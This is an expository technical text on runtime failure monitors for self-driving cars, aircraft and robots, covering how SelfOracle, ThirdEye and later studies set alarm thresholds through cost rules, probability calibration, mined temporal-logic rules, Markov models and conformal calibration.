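SelfOracle's 72 simulations used three driving networks: Nvidia's DAVE-2, and Epoch and Chauffeur from a public Udacity competition. One of the eight conditions was the normal sunshine of the training drives. The others were a day and night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day and night cycle combined with each kind of weather. The weather grew from light to heavy and faded again in a 60-second loop, so the cars met each part of a track in both mild and severe conditions.

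Stocco, Calzana and colleagues compared five image reconstruction methods. Four were autoencoders that work on single images, and the fifth was an LSTM, a network with memory that predicts the current image from the preceding ones. They also tested their own version of DeepRoad, an earlier method that measures how far an image's features lie from those of training images. They used a fitted gamma distribution to set the threshold for each score. The first table gives results for thresholds intended to produce 5% false alarms, and the second for 1%. All rates are shares of windows lasting about three seconds.

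| Score, at the 5% setting | Failures caught | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, injected conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Simple autoencoder | 72% | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| Deep autoencoder | 56% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 4% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| LSTM | 10% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| DeepRoad | 33% | 5.4% | 9.7% |

| Score, at the 1% setting | Failures caught | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, injected conditions |
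|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 60% | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| Deep autoencoder | 11% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | 4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepRoad | 21% | 4.0% | 6.3% |

The 77% figure is for the 5% setting. In the introduction to their 2019 preprint, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues reported it with a 1% false alarm rate in normal conditions, which contradicts their results table. The 2020 published version has the same table but omits that claim.

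Stocco, Calzana and colleagues take the false alarm rates in normal conditions as evidence that the gamma distribution fits. Four of the six scores came close to the target at the 5% setting, but only the deep autoencoder did at the 1% setting. At 1%, the variational and simple autoencoders raised about a fifth of the intended false alarms, and DeepRoad raised four times as many as intended. One would expect this pattern from a curve that fits the middle of the distribution better than the tail, though smoothing and counting by window also affect the comparison. Only nine of the simulations were in normal conditions, so the smallest rates are also uncertain.

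The injected conditions caused many more false alarms. For the variational autoencoder, the rate rose from 4.6% to 11.9% at the 5% setting and from 0.2% to 5.2% at the 1% setting. Much of the injected weather was too mild to make the car fail but unusual enough to raise the score. A figure of "5% false alarms" on a monitor's specification therefore depends on which conditions counted as normal, and a buyer should ask what they were.

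A monitor with a good score can still miss most failures if its threshold is poorly set, as happened with the LSTM. It had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that summarises precision over all possible thresholds and suits data with few failures. It scored 0.329, compared with 0.320 for the variational autoencoder and less than 0.06 for random guessing. Yet it caught just under 10% of failures at the 5% setting. Its threshold was almost certainly too high, since it raised practically no false alarms in normal conditions when the target was 5%. Its errors may fluctuate a lot between frames, in which case smoothing would have lowered them far below a threshold fitted to single frames. Whatever the cause, a developer could have found the problem without any failing runs by comparing the false alarm rate on fresh normal runs with the target.

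The results also varied with the driving network. At the 5% setting, the variational autoencoder caught 81% of failures with Chauffeur and 76% with both DAVE-2 and Epoch. Its false alarm rate in the injected conditions was also lowest with Chauffeur, at 9.6%, compared with 13.4% with DAVE-2 and 14.5% with Epoch. But only 20% of its alarms with Chauffeur were correct, compared with about a third with the other two, because Chauffeur failed less often.

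### ThirdEye and the uncertainty scores

ThirdEye starts from an attention map, which shows how strongly a small change in each pixel would alter the steering. It reduces noise by averaging the maps of 20 slightly altered copies of the image. Stocco and colleagues turned the maps into a score in three ways: the average intensity, the change from one frame to the next, and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the map.

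They tested these scores on 71 simulated laps with 349 failures. The laps included SelfOracle's severe conditions, milder weather without changes in lighting, and normal sunshine with deliberately faulty driving networks. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the version based on changes between frames caught 99% of failures with 44% precision, and SelfOracle caught 86% with 31% precision. The difference was largest for the faulty networks, where the road looks normal and the fault is in the car. In one lap, a faulty network drove straight on at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score passed its threshold a few seconds earlier, but SelfOracle's passed only after the car had left the road and unfamiliar ground appeared on camera.

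Stocco and colleagues summarised the results with F3, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

In the severe conditions, the reported F3 is 80% for ThirdEye and 33% for SelfOracle, an improvement of 142%. The gap is probably exaggerated, because SelfOracle's average precision and recall there were 23% and 87%, which give an F3 of 68%. The reported 33% could come from averaging F3 over very uneven conditions, or from a mistake.

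Grewal and colleagues compared the two monitors again in 2024, and the order reversed. SelfOracle's average F3 was 75% and ThirdEye's was 66%, although ThirdEye still did much better on the faulty networks. They attribute the changed results to adjusting the windows to each recording's actual frame rate, but they had also changed the thresholds. The 2022 comparison used the 5% setting for both monitors, whereas they used the setting that gave each monitor its best result, which was 1% for SelfOracle and 5% for ThirdEye. Part of ThirdEye's original lead may therefore have come from a threshold that did not suit SelfOracle.

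The uncertainty scores did at least as well as both. Deep ensembles reached an F3 of 90% with 5 networks and 94% with 50, and Monte Carlo dropout reached 73 to 76%. Grewal and colleagues tried settings from 5% down to 0.001%. The ensembles performed well throughout this range, but dropout got worse below 1%.

Both teams set these thresholds from very little normal driving, with one lap for each of the three groups of tests. A lap has about 5,500 frames, or a few hundred windows. At the 5% setting, roughly 20 windows exceed the threshold. At 0.1%, the setting chosen for the ensembles, the expected number is less than one, so the threshold depends on the tail of the gamma distribution. The ensembles' steady results suggest that their scores rose so far before a failure that the exact threshold hardly mattered. Dropout's scores did not rise as far, so the exact threshold mattered more.

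Choosing the best setting for each monitor also required failing runs. An engineer who has only normal runs cannot know whether a setting of 5%, 1% or 0.1% will catch the most failures for an acceptable number of false alarms, so they should expect somewhat worse results than those reported.

No choice of threshold helps much if the score stays normal until shortly before a failure. When Grewal and colleagues tested SelfOracle on the faulty networks in normal sunshine, it caught 82% of failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. A car about to hit another in clear weather can produce ordinary images. If the safety analysis lists such hazards, the engineer needs a different score, such as a forecast of the distance between vehicles.

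## Setting a threshold when failing runs are available

With failing runs, an engineer can count misses as well as false alarms at every threshold and weigh one against the other. The engineer can also use the failures to turn the score into an estimated probability of failure, and compare that directly with how serious each kind of error is.

### Trying every cut

An exhaustive search sorts the scores of all the tuning cases and starts with the threshold above the highest score, where the monitor misses every failure and raises no false alarms. It then lowers the threshold past one case at a time. Each failing case it passes turns a miss into a caught failure, and each safe case adds a false alarm. The search recomputes the chosen measure after every step and keeps the threshold that gave the best result. A set of 1,000 cases needs at most 1,001 thresholds, because moving the threshold within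 the gap between two neighbouring scores doesn't change which cases raise an alarm.

Measures such as F1 and the g-mean fix the balance between false alarms and missed failures. With total cost, the engineer chooses that balance by assigning a cost to each type of error. The table below shows the total cost for the invented scores from the first section, which cover 20 safe cases and 20 cases before a failure. Each false alarm has a cost of 1.

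| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | If a miss costs 3 | If a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | **12** |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 | **10** | 17 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | **6** | 12 | 33 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 19 | 61 |
| 6 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 33 | 110 |

When misses are weighted heavily, the search puts the threshold just below the lowest-scoring failure, so the threshold depends on that one failure. If failures come independently from the same source, the chance that the next one scores lower than all n recorded failures is 1/(n + 1). That is 17% with five recorded failures and 5% with twenty.

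Tuning on only one kind of failure causes a worse error. Suppose the simulator had produced only the nine failures that scored 7 or 8, perhaps because all of them happened in heavy rain. A threshold of 6 would then catch every failure in the tuning set without any false alarms, so no other threshold could do better, however misses and false alarms were weighted. But it would miss the other 11 failures in the full set of 20.

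### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a failure follows if the system carries on. An alarm is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a needless stop. Silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed failure. The alarm is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

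If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The limit depends only on this ratio, which helps because people may agree on a rough ratio even when they can't agree on how much harm a crash does.

The derivation assumes that a correct alarm causes no loss and always prevents the failure. Suppose instead that every stop causes a loss of C_false, whether or not it was needed, and that the fallback prevents only a share e of failures. An alarm is then worth raising when p > C_false / (e × C_miss). With a fallback that works half the time, the limit in the example doubles to 0.2%.

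The rule also assumes that each decision is the only chance to raise the alarm, but a monitor that recomputes its score ten times a second can wait. If braking would work just as well half a second later, the next few frames may make it clear whether braking is needed. The rule is therefore best suited to the last moment when the fallback can still prevent the failure.

### Turning a score into a probability

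The cost rule needs a true probability, meaning that, for example, about 2% of the cases rated at 2% should end in failure. A reconstruction error of 0.056 is not a probability. The output of a neural network trained to tell safe cases from failing ones lies between 0 and 1, but it often isn't a true probability either.

Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, tested this on two simple simulated systems that act on camera images: a racing car that had to stay on its track and a cart that had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright. Their networks took a short sequence of images and predicted whether the system would be safe a set number of steps later. The raw outputs were too extreme, with high values too high and low values too low.

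The remedy is a calibrator, a function fitted on separate data that converts the raw output into a probability. Mao and colleagues tried several types and kept the one with the smallest error. For the racing car this was isotonic regression, which assumes only that the probability never falls as the output rises. In an invented example, three groups of 100 cases have outputs near 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and contain 20, 16 and 40 failures. The failure rate falls between the first two groups, so the method merges them and assigns 18% to both, while the third group stays at 40%.

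To check the result, the engineer sorts fresh cases into bins by predicted probability and compares each bin's average prediction with its actual share of failures. A plot of these pairs is a reliability diagram, and a well-calibrated predictor stays close to the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the plot in one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average prediction − actual share of failures|

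Calibration lowered this error in both systems, even for predictions far ahead. Mao and colleagues also calculated a bound on the gap in each bin, meant to hold in 95% of cases. The bounds averaged 2.2 percentage points for the racing car and 0.41 for the cart. They come from resampling one data set, so they don't cover a new track or different lighting. Mao and colleagues split their data at random, apparently without keeping data from the same run together, so the gaps may be larger on new runs.

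The engineer should check the ROC-AUC as well as the ECE, because a predictor that gave every case the average failure rate would have an ECE of zero but be useless as a monitor. The ECE can also hide errors near a limit as low as 0.1%. Confirming a prediction of 0.1% takes about 10,000 independent cases with predictions near that value, which would contain around ten failures. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) plots only bins with at least 50 cases. That is a sensible minimum for large probabilities, but a bin of 50 would most likely contain no failures whether the true probability was 0.1% or 1%. The paper also reports a version of the ECE that counts only the bins where the monitor overestimates safety, since those errors lead to misses.

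### Correcting for how often failures occur

A calibrated probability is right only for the mix of cases that produced it. In SelfOracle's tests, for example, about 6% of the windows preceded a failure, far more than on a real road. If only the mix changes, the correction is simple in terms of odds, which are p / (1 − p):

odds in use = odds in simulation × (failure odds in use / failure odds in simulation)

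This follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of failure after seeing a score equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times as common that score is among failing cases as among safe ones. That multiplier stays the same when only the proportion of failing cases changes.

A reading of 50% has odds of 1. If 6% of simulated cases fail, the failure odds in simulation are 0.06/0.94, or 0.064. If one case in 10,000 fails in use, the failure odds there are 0.0001. The corrected odds are 1 × 0.0001/0.064, or 0.0016, which is a probability of about 0.16%. This is above the 0.1% limit, so the alarm is justified.

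The formula can also be solved for the simulated reading at which an alarm becomes worthwhile. The table assumes that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and that 6% of simulated cases fail.

| Failures in use | True probability behind a 50% reading | Reading at which to raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016% | 86% |

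If the failure frequency is one in 10,000, an engineer who skips the correction and raises the alarm at a reading of 0.1% would be stopping the machine for risks of about one in 640,000. The table also shows how much the results depend on the failure frequency in use, which may be known only to within a factor of ten before the machine enters service.

The threshold is easier to check when the data contain many failures. Mao and colleagues balanced their data so that half the cases were unsafe. If one case in 10,000 fails in use and the costs are unchanged, the alarm should then start at a reading of 91%, which corresponds to a true failure probability of about 0.1%. An error of 2.2 points in that reading would put the true probability between 0.08% and 0.14%, which is tolerable. The same error in a reading of 0.1% would be 22 times the reading.

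All this assumes that simulated failures differ from real ones only in how often they occur, and that the same is true of safe cases. The assumption fails if a search for crashes keeps finding the same kind. The estimated probability of failure is then too high for scores typical of that kind and too low for scores typical of other kinds.

An engineer who needs only one fixed threshold can skip the probabilities and include the failure frequency in the exhaustive search. In the invented example, suppose that one case in 10,000 fails and a miss costs 1,000. Per 10,000 cases, a threshold of 2 then costs about 6,000, a threshold of 5 costs 800 and a threshold of 6 costs 550, compared with 1,000 for no monitor. The lowest-cost threshold misses more than half the failures, because any lower threshold would add more in false-alarm costs than it would save by preventing failures. The threshold of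 6 produced no false alarms among 20 safe cases, but its true false-alarm rate could easily be 5%, and the monitor would then cost more than it saves.

### Mining readable rules

Setting a threshold on one score requires learning only one number, so it suits small sets of failing runs. With more failing runs, an engineer can learn a rule that combines several measurements or uses their order in time.

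Nesterini and colleagues learn such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measurements over time. One rule from their car-following scenario is

F[321, ∞) G (black pixels < 37.6)

G means "at every moment from now on", and F[321, ∞) means "at some moment from step 321 onwards". A run satisfies the rule if, from some moment at or after step 321, the camera image always has fewer than 37.6 black pixels. Many black pixels suggest that the car is too close to a dark object. Both 321 and 37.6 are learned thresholds.

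The program starts with a random formula and finds the constants that give the lowest error score. It then replaces part of the formula with a random alternative, fits the constants again and repeats. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse formula, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck. The error score is mainly the share of safe runs judged unsafe plus the share of unsafe runs judged safe. Where 5% of runs are unsafe, one miss counts as much as 19 false alarms. A large penalty when either share exceeds 70% stops the program from settling on a formula that classifies every run as safe.

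Nesterini and colleagues learned ten temporal logic formulas, each from a different set of 200 runs. For each test run, they added up the margins by which it satisfied or broke the formulas, and predicted a failure if the total was zero or negative. In the car-following scenario, this caught 53 of 69 failures on average, and 95% of its alarms were correct. Two older methods called every run safe, and a third caught two failures. All three older methods minimised the overall share of errors, so much of the gap probably comes from the choice of what to minimise and not from the temporal logic.

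In the traffic-cone experiment, each formula was learned from only about ten failing runs. Over ten repeats, the monitor caught 96% of failures on average, with an average precision of 81%. But its average accuracy of 93% implies about 27 false alarms per 400 test runs, which is more than the number of failures. A few repeats probably raised nearly all of these false alarms, which would explain why average precision was still high.

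The program tries many formulas, so with ten failures it can find one that separates them from the safe runs by chance. A person may notice this if the rule is readable. For example, the leading car in the simulation was black, so anyone reading the formula can see that the pixel limit may not suit a white car or a different camera. Such a dependence would be hard to spot in the decision trees that one of the older methods produced for the same scenario, which had 100 to 200 nodes.

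Because the rule is readable, we can also see a problem with using it live. In a finite recording longer than 321 steps, "from some moment on" depends only on the last frame. The experiment applied each rule once per run, 100 steps before the end. In live use, the end of the run isn't known in advance, so the monitor would have to apply the rule at every step, which gives it many more chances to raise a false alarm.

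Mined rules are better when people must review or certify the monitor and can name the measurements that matter. Learning the ten car-following formulas took 16 hours, but this adds time only at the design stage.

### Forecasting a safety margin

If the machine can measure its distance from a physical limit, the engineer can keep that limit fixed and choose how cautious the forecast should be. Sharifi and colleagues did this in 2024 for the taxiing aircraft, with limits of 5 degrees on its heading and 5 metres on its distance from the centreline. Their network forecast both values for the next three seconds at several probability levels. At level q, the true value should stay below the forecast with probability q. The monitor raises an alarm if any of the three forecasts reaches the limit.

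Choosing q amounts to applying the cost rule. If the forecast at level q just reaches the limit, the probability of a violation at that second is 1 − q. A level of 0.995 therefore means an alarm at 0.5%, which is right when a miss costs 199 times as much as a false alarm. Training uses the same ratio. The network's loss at level q is

q × (amount by which the forecast is too low) + (1 − q) × (amount by which it is too high)

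so at 0.995, a forecast that is too low costs 199 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

Sharifi and colleagues simulated 1,996 taxiing runs of about 200 seconds each. They also used 175 short driving episodes cut from 31 laps in ThirdEye's recordings. In these episodes, the car had to stay within 5 metres of the centreline. The table gives the share of violations that the best of four forecasting networks caught and the share of its alarms that were correct.

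| Level q | Aircraft distance: caught / correct | Aircraft heading: caught / correct | Car distance: caught / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.5% / 99.3% | 61.8% / 80.4% | 62.7% / 88.0% |
| 0.95 | 99.7% / 96.7% | 81.5% / 51.5% | 91.8% / 71.4% |
| 0.975 | 99.8% / 95.7% | 85.7% / 45.1% | 94.9% / 67.9% |
| 0.995 | 100.0% / 92.4% | 93.2% / 30.8% | 98.5% / 60.5% |

The aircraft distance results look better than they are. In many runs, the aircraft kept following an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real centreline. The reported figures imply about 49,000 distance violations in the test data, compared with about 2,300 heading violations. Most of the distance forecasts were probably for an aircraft already beyond the limit, which needs no warning. The test data were also the last fifth of the same runs that supplied the training data, so the network had already trained on earlier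 parts of each run. The heading results are a better guide to predicting new violations, though they have the same problem with test data.

The probability level needs checking, like any other probability. When Sharifi and colleagues raised the level for heading from 0.975 to 0.995, the monitor caught about 172 more violations and raised about 2,420 more false alarms, so about 7% of the added alarms were correct. If the forecasts were accurate, the probability of a violation in each of these cases would be below 2.5% at any one second and at most 7.5% over all three seconds. The observed 7% is close to that maximum, which suggests that the forecasts were somewhat too optimistic.

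A margin forecast is better when the machine can measure the margin and the limit is clear. It also helps when failures are scarce, because the network learns from every second of every run. If the operator later reduces the limit from 5 metres to 4, the same forecasts still apply. But the upper levels depend on the rare runs with large deviations. If the machine drifts slowly to one side in all of those runs, the network can't learn about sudden swerves from them, and its 0.995 forecast can be far too low when one begins.

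### Estimating risk with a Markov model

A third approach is to learn how the system moves between situations and calculate the risk from that. In a hidden Markov model, the system is in one of a finite number of states, such as a combination of positions for a landing aircraft and a vehicle on the runway, and moves between them with set probabilities. The monitor receives only noisy observations, so it keeps a probability for each state and updates these with every observation. From them it calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps, and it raises an alarm when this risk exceeds a threshold. The cost rule can supply this threshold directly.

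The simplest way to estimate the probabilities is to count transitions. If the simulated system left a state 200 times and 4 of those transitions were to a collision, the estimate is 2%. If the system visited a state three times without a collision, the estimate is zero, even though three visits are far too few to rule out a collision.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a range that narrows as data accumulate, and calculates the highest risk that the ranges allow. Suppose a range starts at 1 to 99% and counts as much as ten observations. Its upper end is still about 50% after ten visits without a collision, and falls to 1% after 990.

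Skurka and colleagues compared both versions with an ideal monitor that uses the true probabilities. In a simulation of two robots, where one has to avoid the other, the simple version underestimated the risk in almost half the test runs, though usually by little, while the version with ranges almost never underestimated it. In another test, built to include very rare situations, the simple version rated some very dangerous runs as low-risk. Two methods that predict risk directly from the observations, without a model of the system, were less accurate than the version with ranges, even when given as much data.

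This caution can cause needless alarms when the alarm limit is low. In the example above, the upper end of the range falls below 0.1% only after about 9,900 visits without a collision. Until then, the monitor may raise an alarm whenever the system enters that state, only because the simulator seldom went there. Skurka and colleagues reduce the problem by running extra simulations around the situations where the estimated risk is most uncertain. In one test, this gave an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states. On their largest airport models, every learned monitor was still far from the ideal one. They suspect that violations were too rare there and that learning stopped too early.

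Engineers who know the physics of the system need to learn less from runs. Cleaveland and colleagues modelled two water tanks that must neither overflow nor run dry. They used equations to describe how the water moves, and 100 simulated runs only to learn the errors in the estimated water levels. Calculating the risk for all 51,005 starting situations in advance took about 24 hours, but the monitor then only had to look up the answer. In 500 test runs, 74 of which ended in failure, averaging the risk over all plausible water levels instead of using the single best estimate lowered the ECE from 0.016 to 0.003 and raised the ROC-AUC from 83% to 87%.

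Markov models are preferable when a few variables describe the situation well and the sensors are noisy. They become impractical as variables multiply, since every combination of values is a separate state. They also fail when the engineer leaves out a variable that matters. Skurka and colleagues tested this by hiding some variables from the learning program. In one test, on a simulated board game, even the version with ranges underestimated the risk in a significant number of runs, because the ranges account for scarce data about the listed states but not for a missing variable. This mistake is easy to overlook when the simulated failures are all of one kind. For example, if every simulated collision involves a vehicle crossing the runway from the left, a model that ignores vehicles on the right will fit all the runs but give no warning of collisions with those vehicles.

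## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A percentile or a fitted curve estimates the error rate, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Conformal calibration gives an upper bound on the error rate. The bound holds for any score and any distribution of scores, as long as the calibration runs and the runs monitored in use are exchangeable, which is true when they all come independently from the same source.

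### The threshold as a ranked score

The engineer first reduces each normal run in the calibration set to one number, its highest score, or peak. With a constant threshold, a run has a false alarm exactly when its peak is above the threshold, so the peaks are all the engineer needs. (Thresholds that change during a run need a different summary.)

Suppose there are 19 calibration runs, and the machine then makes one more normal run. If all 20 runs are exchangeable, the new run's peak is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. A threshold at the highest of the 19 recorded peaks therefore gives a false alarm in at most 5% of new normal runs.

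The same argument works for n runs and any tolerated rate α. If the threshold is the recorded peak with rank k, counting from the lowest, the new peak is above it with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), or less if some peaks are equal. To keep this at or below α, the engineer uses

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 runs and α = 5%, k is 191, so the threshold is the tenth-highest peak.

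A 1% target needs at least 99 runs. With 98, the formula gives rank 99, which doesn't exist. Only an infinite threshold could then guarantee 1%, and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

The extra 1 in the formula matters for small samples. With 19 runs, the default percentile function in many statistics programs puts the 95% threshold a tenth of the way from the second-highest peak to the highest. That threshold gives false alarms in about 9% of new runs on average, almost twice the target.

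In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitor two-armed robots that handle cables in a data centre. They explain that the ranking has to use whole runs because neighbouring time steps in a run are correlated and so aren't exchangeable, while whole runs can be. They smooth each run's scores, take the maximum and rank the maxima. Their final threshold is the average of 32 thresholds, each set from a random half of the held-out normal runs. The ranking argument applies to each of the 32 thresholds but not to their average, so the error rate is probably close to the target but no longer guaranteed.

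The score is also more likely to cross the threshold in a longer run. If the calibration runs last two minutes and the machine's journeys last twenty, a 5% false alarm rate per calibration run could mean false alarms in about 40% of journeys. The calibration runs should be as long as the journeys.

The engineer must also finalize everything that affects the score, including the smoothing, before ranking the runs. Trying ten versions of a score on the calibration set and keeping the one that looks best invalidates the bound.

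### Which error the bound covers

Like a percentile threshold, a threshold set this way on normal runs guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on misses. A monitor whose peak scores were random numbers would still meet the false alarm bound. At the 5% setting, it would raise an alarm in 5% of normal runs and 5% of failing runs, missing the other 95% of failures.

Agia tested a more sensible score with this kind of calibration. The score adds up the differences between the movements a robot plans at one moment and those it plans shortly afterwards, over the whole run. The sum never falls, so its final value is also its peak. At a 5% setting, the monitor caught 99% of failures in a box-closing task, where the robots failed by moving erratically. It caught only 12% of failures in another task, where two robots had to lay a cover over an object and often put it in the wrong place without hesitation.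 Its false alarm rates in the two tasks were 6% and 7%.

To bound the miss rate, the engineer needs failing runs and has to reverse the ranking. Each failing run is now represented by its highest score up to the last moment when an alarm would still help. By the same argument as before, a new failing run falls below the j-th lowest recorded value with probability at most j/(n + 1). The engineer uses

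j = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

where the brackets now mean rounding down, and puts the threshold just below the j-th lowest value. With 19 failing runs and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, j is 1, so the threshold goes just below the lowest value.

In an early use of this approach, *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) combined conformal calibration with a simulator to tune a driver warning system and a monitor for a robot that grasps objects. They proved that the method can guarantee a miss rate of ε with as few as 1/ε data points. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, although false alarm rates were low in their tests.

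The invented scores from the first section show how far apart the two thresholds can be. Here, the 20 safe cases represent the peaks of 20 normal runs, and the 20 cases before a failure represent the values from 20 failing runs.

| Guarantee | Threshold | False alarms in the sample | Misses in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% false alarms | 6 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| At most 5% misses | 2 | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

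An engineer with both kinds of run can use the normal runs to calculate the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within their bound, and the failing runs to calculate the highest threshold that keeps misses within theirs. If the first is below the second, a threshold between them meets both targets. Here the first is 6 and the second is 2, so no threshold meets both, and the engineer has to accept a weaker target or find a better score.

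### How many runs to collect

The 5% bound applies to the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. One set may happen to contain only runs with low peaks, and the threshold will then be too low for as long as the machine uses it.

This risk is easy to calculate when the threshold is the highest peak among the calibration runs. The true false alarm rate is above 10% only if every calibration run stayed below the score that exactly 10% of all normal runs exceed. Each run does so with probability 0.9, so the chance that all 19 independent runs do is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. The chance that the true rate is above 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%.

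An engineer who needs confidence in one particular threshold can calculate how many runs it requires. For 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 5%, the number of runs n must satisfy 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes at least 59 runs. Lowering the limit to 1% raises the minimum to 299 runs.

| Tolerated error rate | Runs for a bound on average | Runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
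| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The last column assumes that the threshold is the highest peak, which can make the monitor miss more failures than necessary. With 93 runs, the engineer can use the second-highest peak and still be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. With 124 runs, the engineer can use the third-highest. The same numbers of runs apply to limiting the miss rate, except that the runs must be failing ones and the threshold is set from the lowest peaks.

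More runs also make the true error rate more predictable. With a 5% target and 19 runs, the true rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. With 199 runs the standard deviation is 1.5 points, and with 999 it is 0.7. Simulated normal runs are usually easy to generate, so there is seldom a good reason to stop at 19 if the simulator is adequate. Failing runs and runs on real hardware are harder to get.

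According to Agia, this averaging is why the measured false alarm rates didn't match the bound exactly. Three versions of the consistency score, with thresholds set from 50 simulated runs, gave false alarms in 5%, 6% and 10% of successful box-closing runs in familiar conditions. For a chair-pushing task on a real robot, Agia had only ten calibration runs and again used the 95th percentile. Ten runs can't support a 5% bound, since the lowest rate they can guarantee is 1 in 11, or 9.1%. In the test, the monitor raised a false alarm in one of ten successful runs.

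The bound also averages over the conditions in the calibration set. Suppose 80% of a delivery robot's runs are in dry weather and 20% in rain. A 5% false alarm rate overall could mean 2% in dry weather and 17% in rain. If the operator needs 5% in both, the engineer has to calibrate a separate threshold for each, using at least 19 runs per threshold, and the robot must be able to detect whether it is raining.

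### Flight testing: a bound on misses

Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers know only roughly, and they need a clear signal to abandon a manoeuvre before it becomes dangerous. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, simulated one such manoeuvre, in which the pilot applies the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. Each flight used a different random set of aircraft parameters. A flight became unsafe when its sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the monitor had to raise an alarm at least 0.25 seconds earlier.

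The monitor uses a linear formula to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three readings. Its score is the squared distance from the predicted state to the nearest recorded safe example minus the squared distance to the nearest recorded unsafe one, so the score rises as the predicted state moves towards the unsafe examples.

Feldman and colleagues ran the simulator until they had 50 unsafe flights, which they used both as the monitor's unsafe examples and as its calibration set. Each flight is at distance zero from itself, which would make the calibration scores misleading, so they scored each flight against the other 49. With 50 flights, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

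Reusing the flights in this way helps when failures are scarce. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, applied the method to a quadcopter with 25 unsafe flights, enough to guarantee a miss rate of 3.8%. A random forest, a standard type of classifier, needed separate flights for training and calibration, which left ten for calibration. The lowest miss rate it could guarantee was therefore 9.1%. The study also compared monitors built from safe flights only, unsafe flights only, or both. All three kept to the guaranteed error rate over 20 repetitions, but the monitor that used both had fewer false alarms.

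In the flight-test study, Feldman and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with ten different sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested on 500 trajectories. They varied the tolerated miss rate and compared their monitor with four alternatives:

- the same monitor without the prediction step;
- a version that replaced the prediction with a general method of data compression;
- the current sideways acceleration alone;
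- the predicted sideways acceleration alone.

The average miss rate stayed below the target for every monitor except the one based on predicted acceleration, which was slightly above it in places. Feldman and colleagues attribute this to averaging over only ten sets. So the bound held even for the weak scores. The predicted-acceleration monitor left the most safe flights undisturbed, ahead of the nearest-example score, which isn't surprising because the experiment defined failure as exceeding an acceleration limit. The nearest-example score is meant for requirements that a computer can't check in flight, such as a limit that depends on a slow structural calculation.

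The pilot can also watch a continuous reading between 0 and 1 and abandon the manoeuvre when it exceeds the tolerated miss rate. A reading of 0.4 means that, at the moment the alarm was due, about 40% of failing flights looked no more dangerous than this one does now. It doesn't mean that this flight has a 40% chance of failing.

A lead time of 0.25 seconds is also very short for a human pilot, because a person needs about that long just to react to a simple signal, before moving the controls. An engineer could repeat the calibration for a longer lead time and get the same bound on misses, but the predictions would be less accurate and the monitor would probably interrupt more safe flights.

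### Surgical robots: a bound on false alarms

The surgical monitor in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* uses only successful runs. Its network learns from expert demonstrations how the camera image normally changes after a given series of movements, and its score measures how unusual the actual change is. The team tested it on two tasks in simulation (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two on real hardware (pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube).

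The team set thresholds using 19 successful runs per task and a 5% target, so each threshold was the highest of 19 peaks. The test set had 80 successful runs and 320 failed ones, covering 20 kinds of failure. The team calibrated the monitor separately for a camera on the robot's wrist and a fixed camera with a view of the whole scene.

| Camera | False alarms | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 306 of 320 (95.6%) |
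| Fixed | 0 of 80 (0%) | 148 of 320 (46.2%) |

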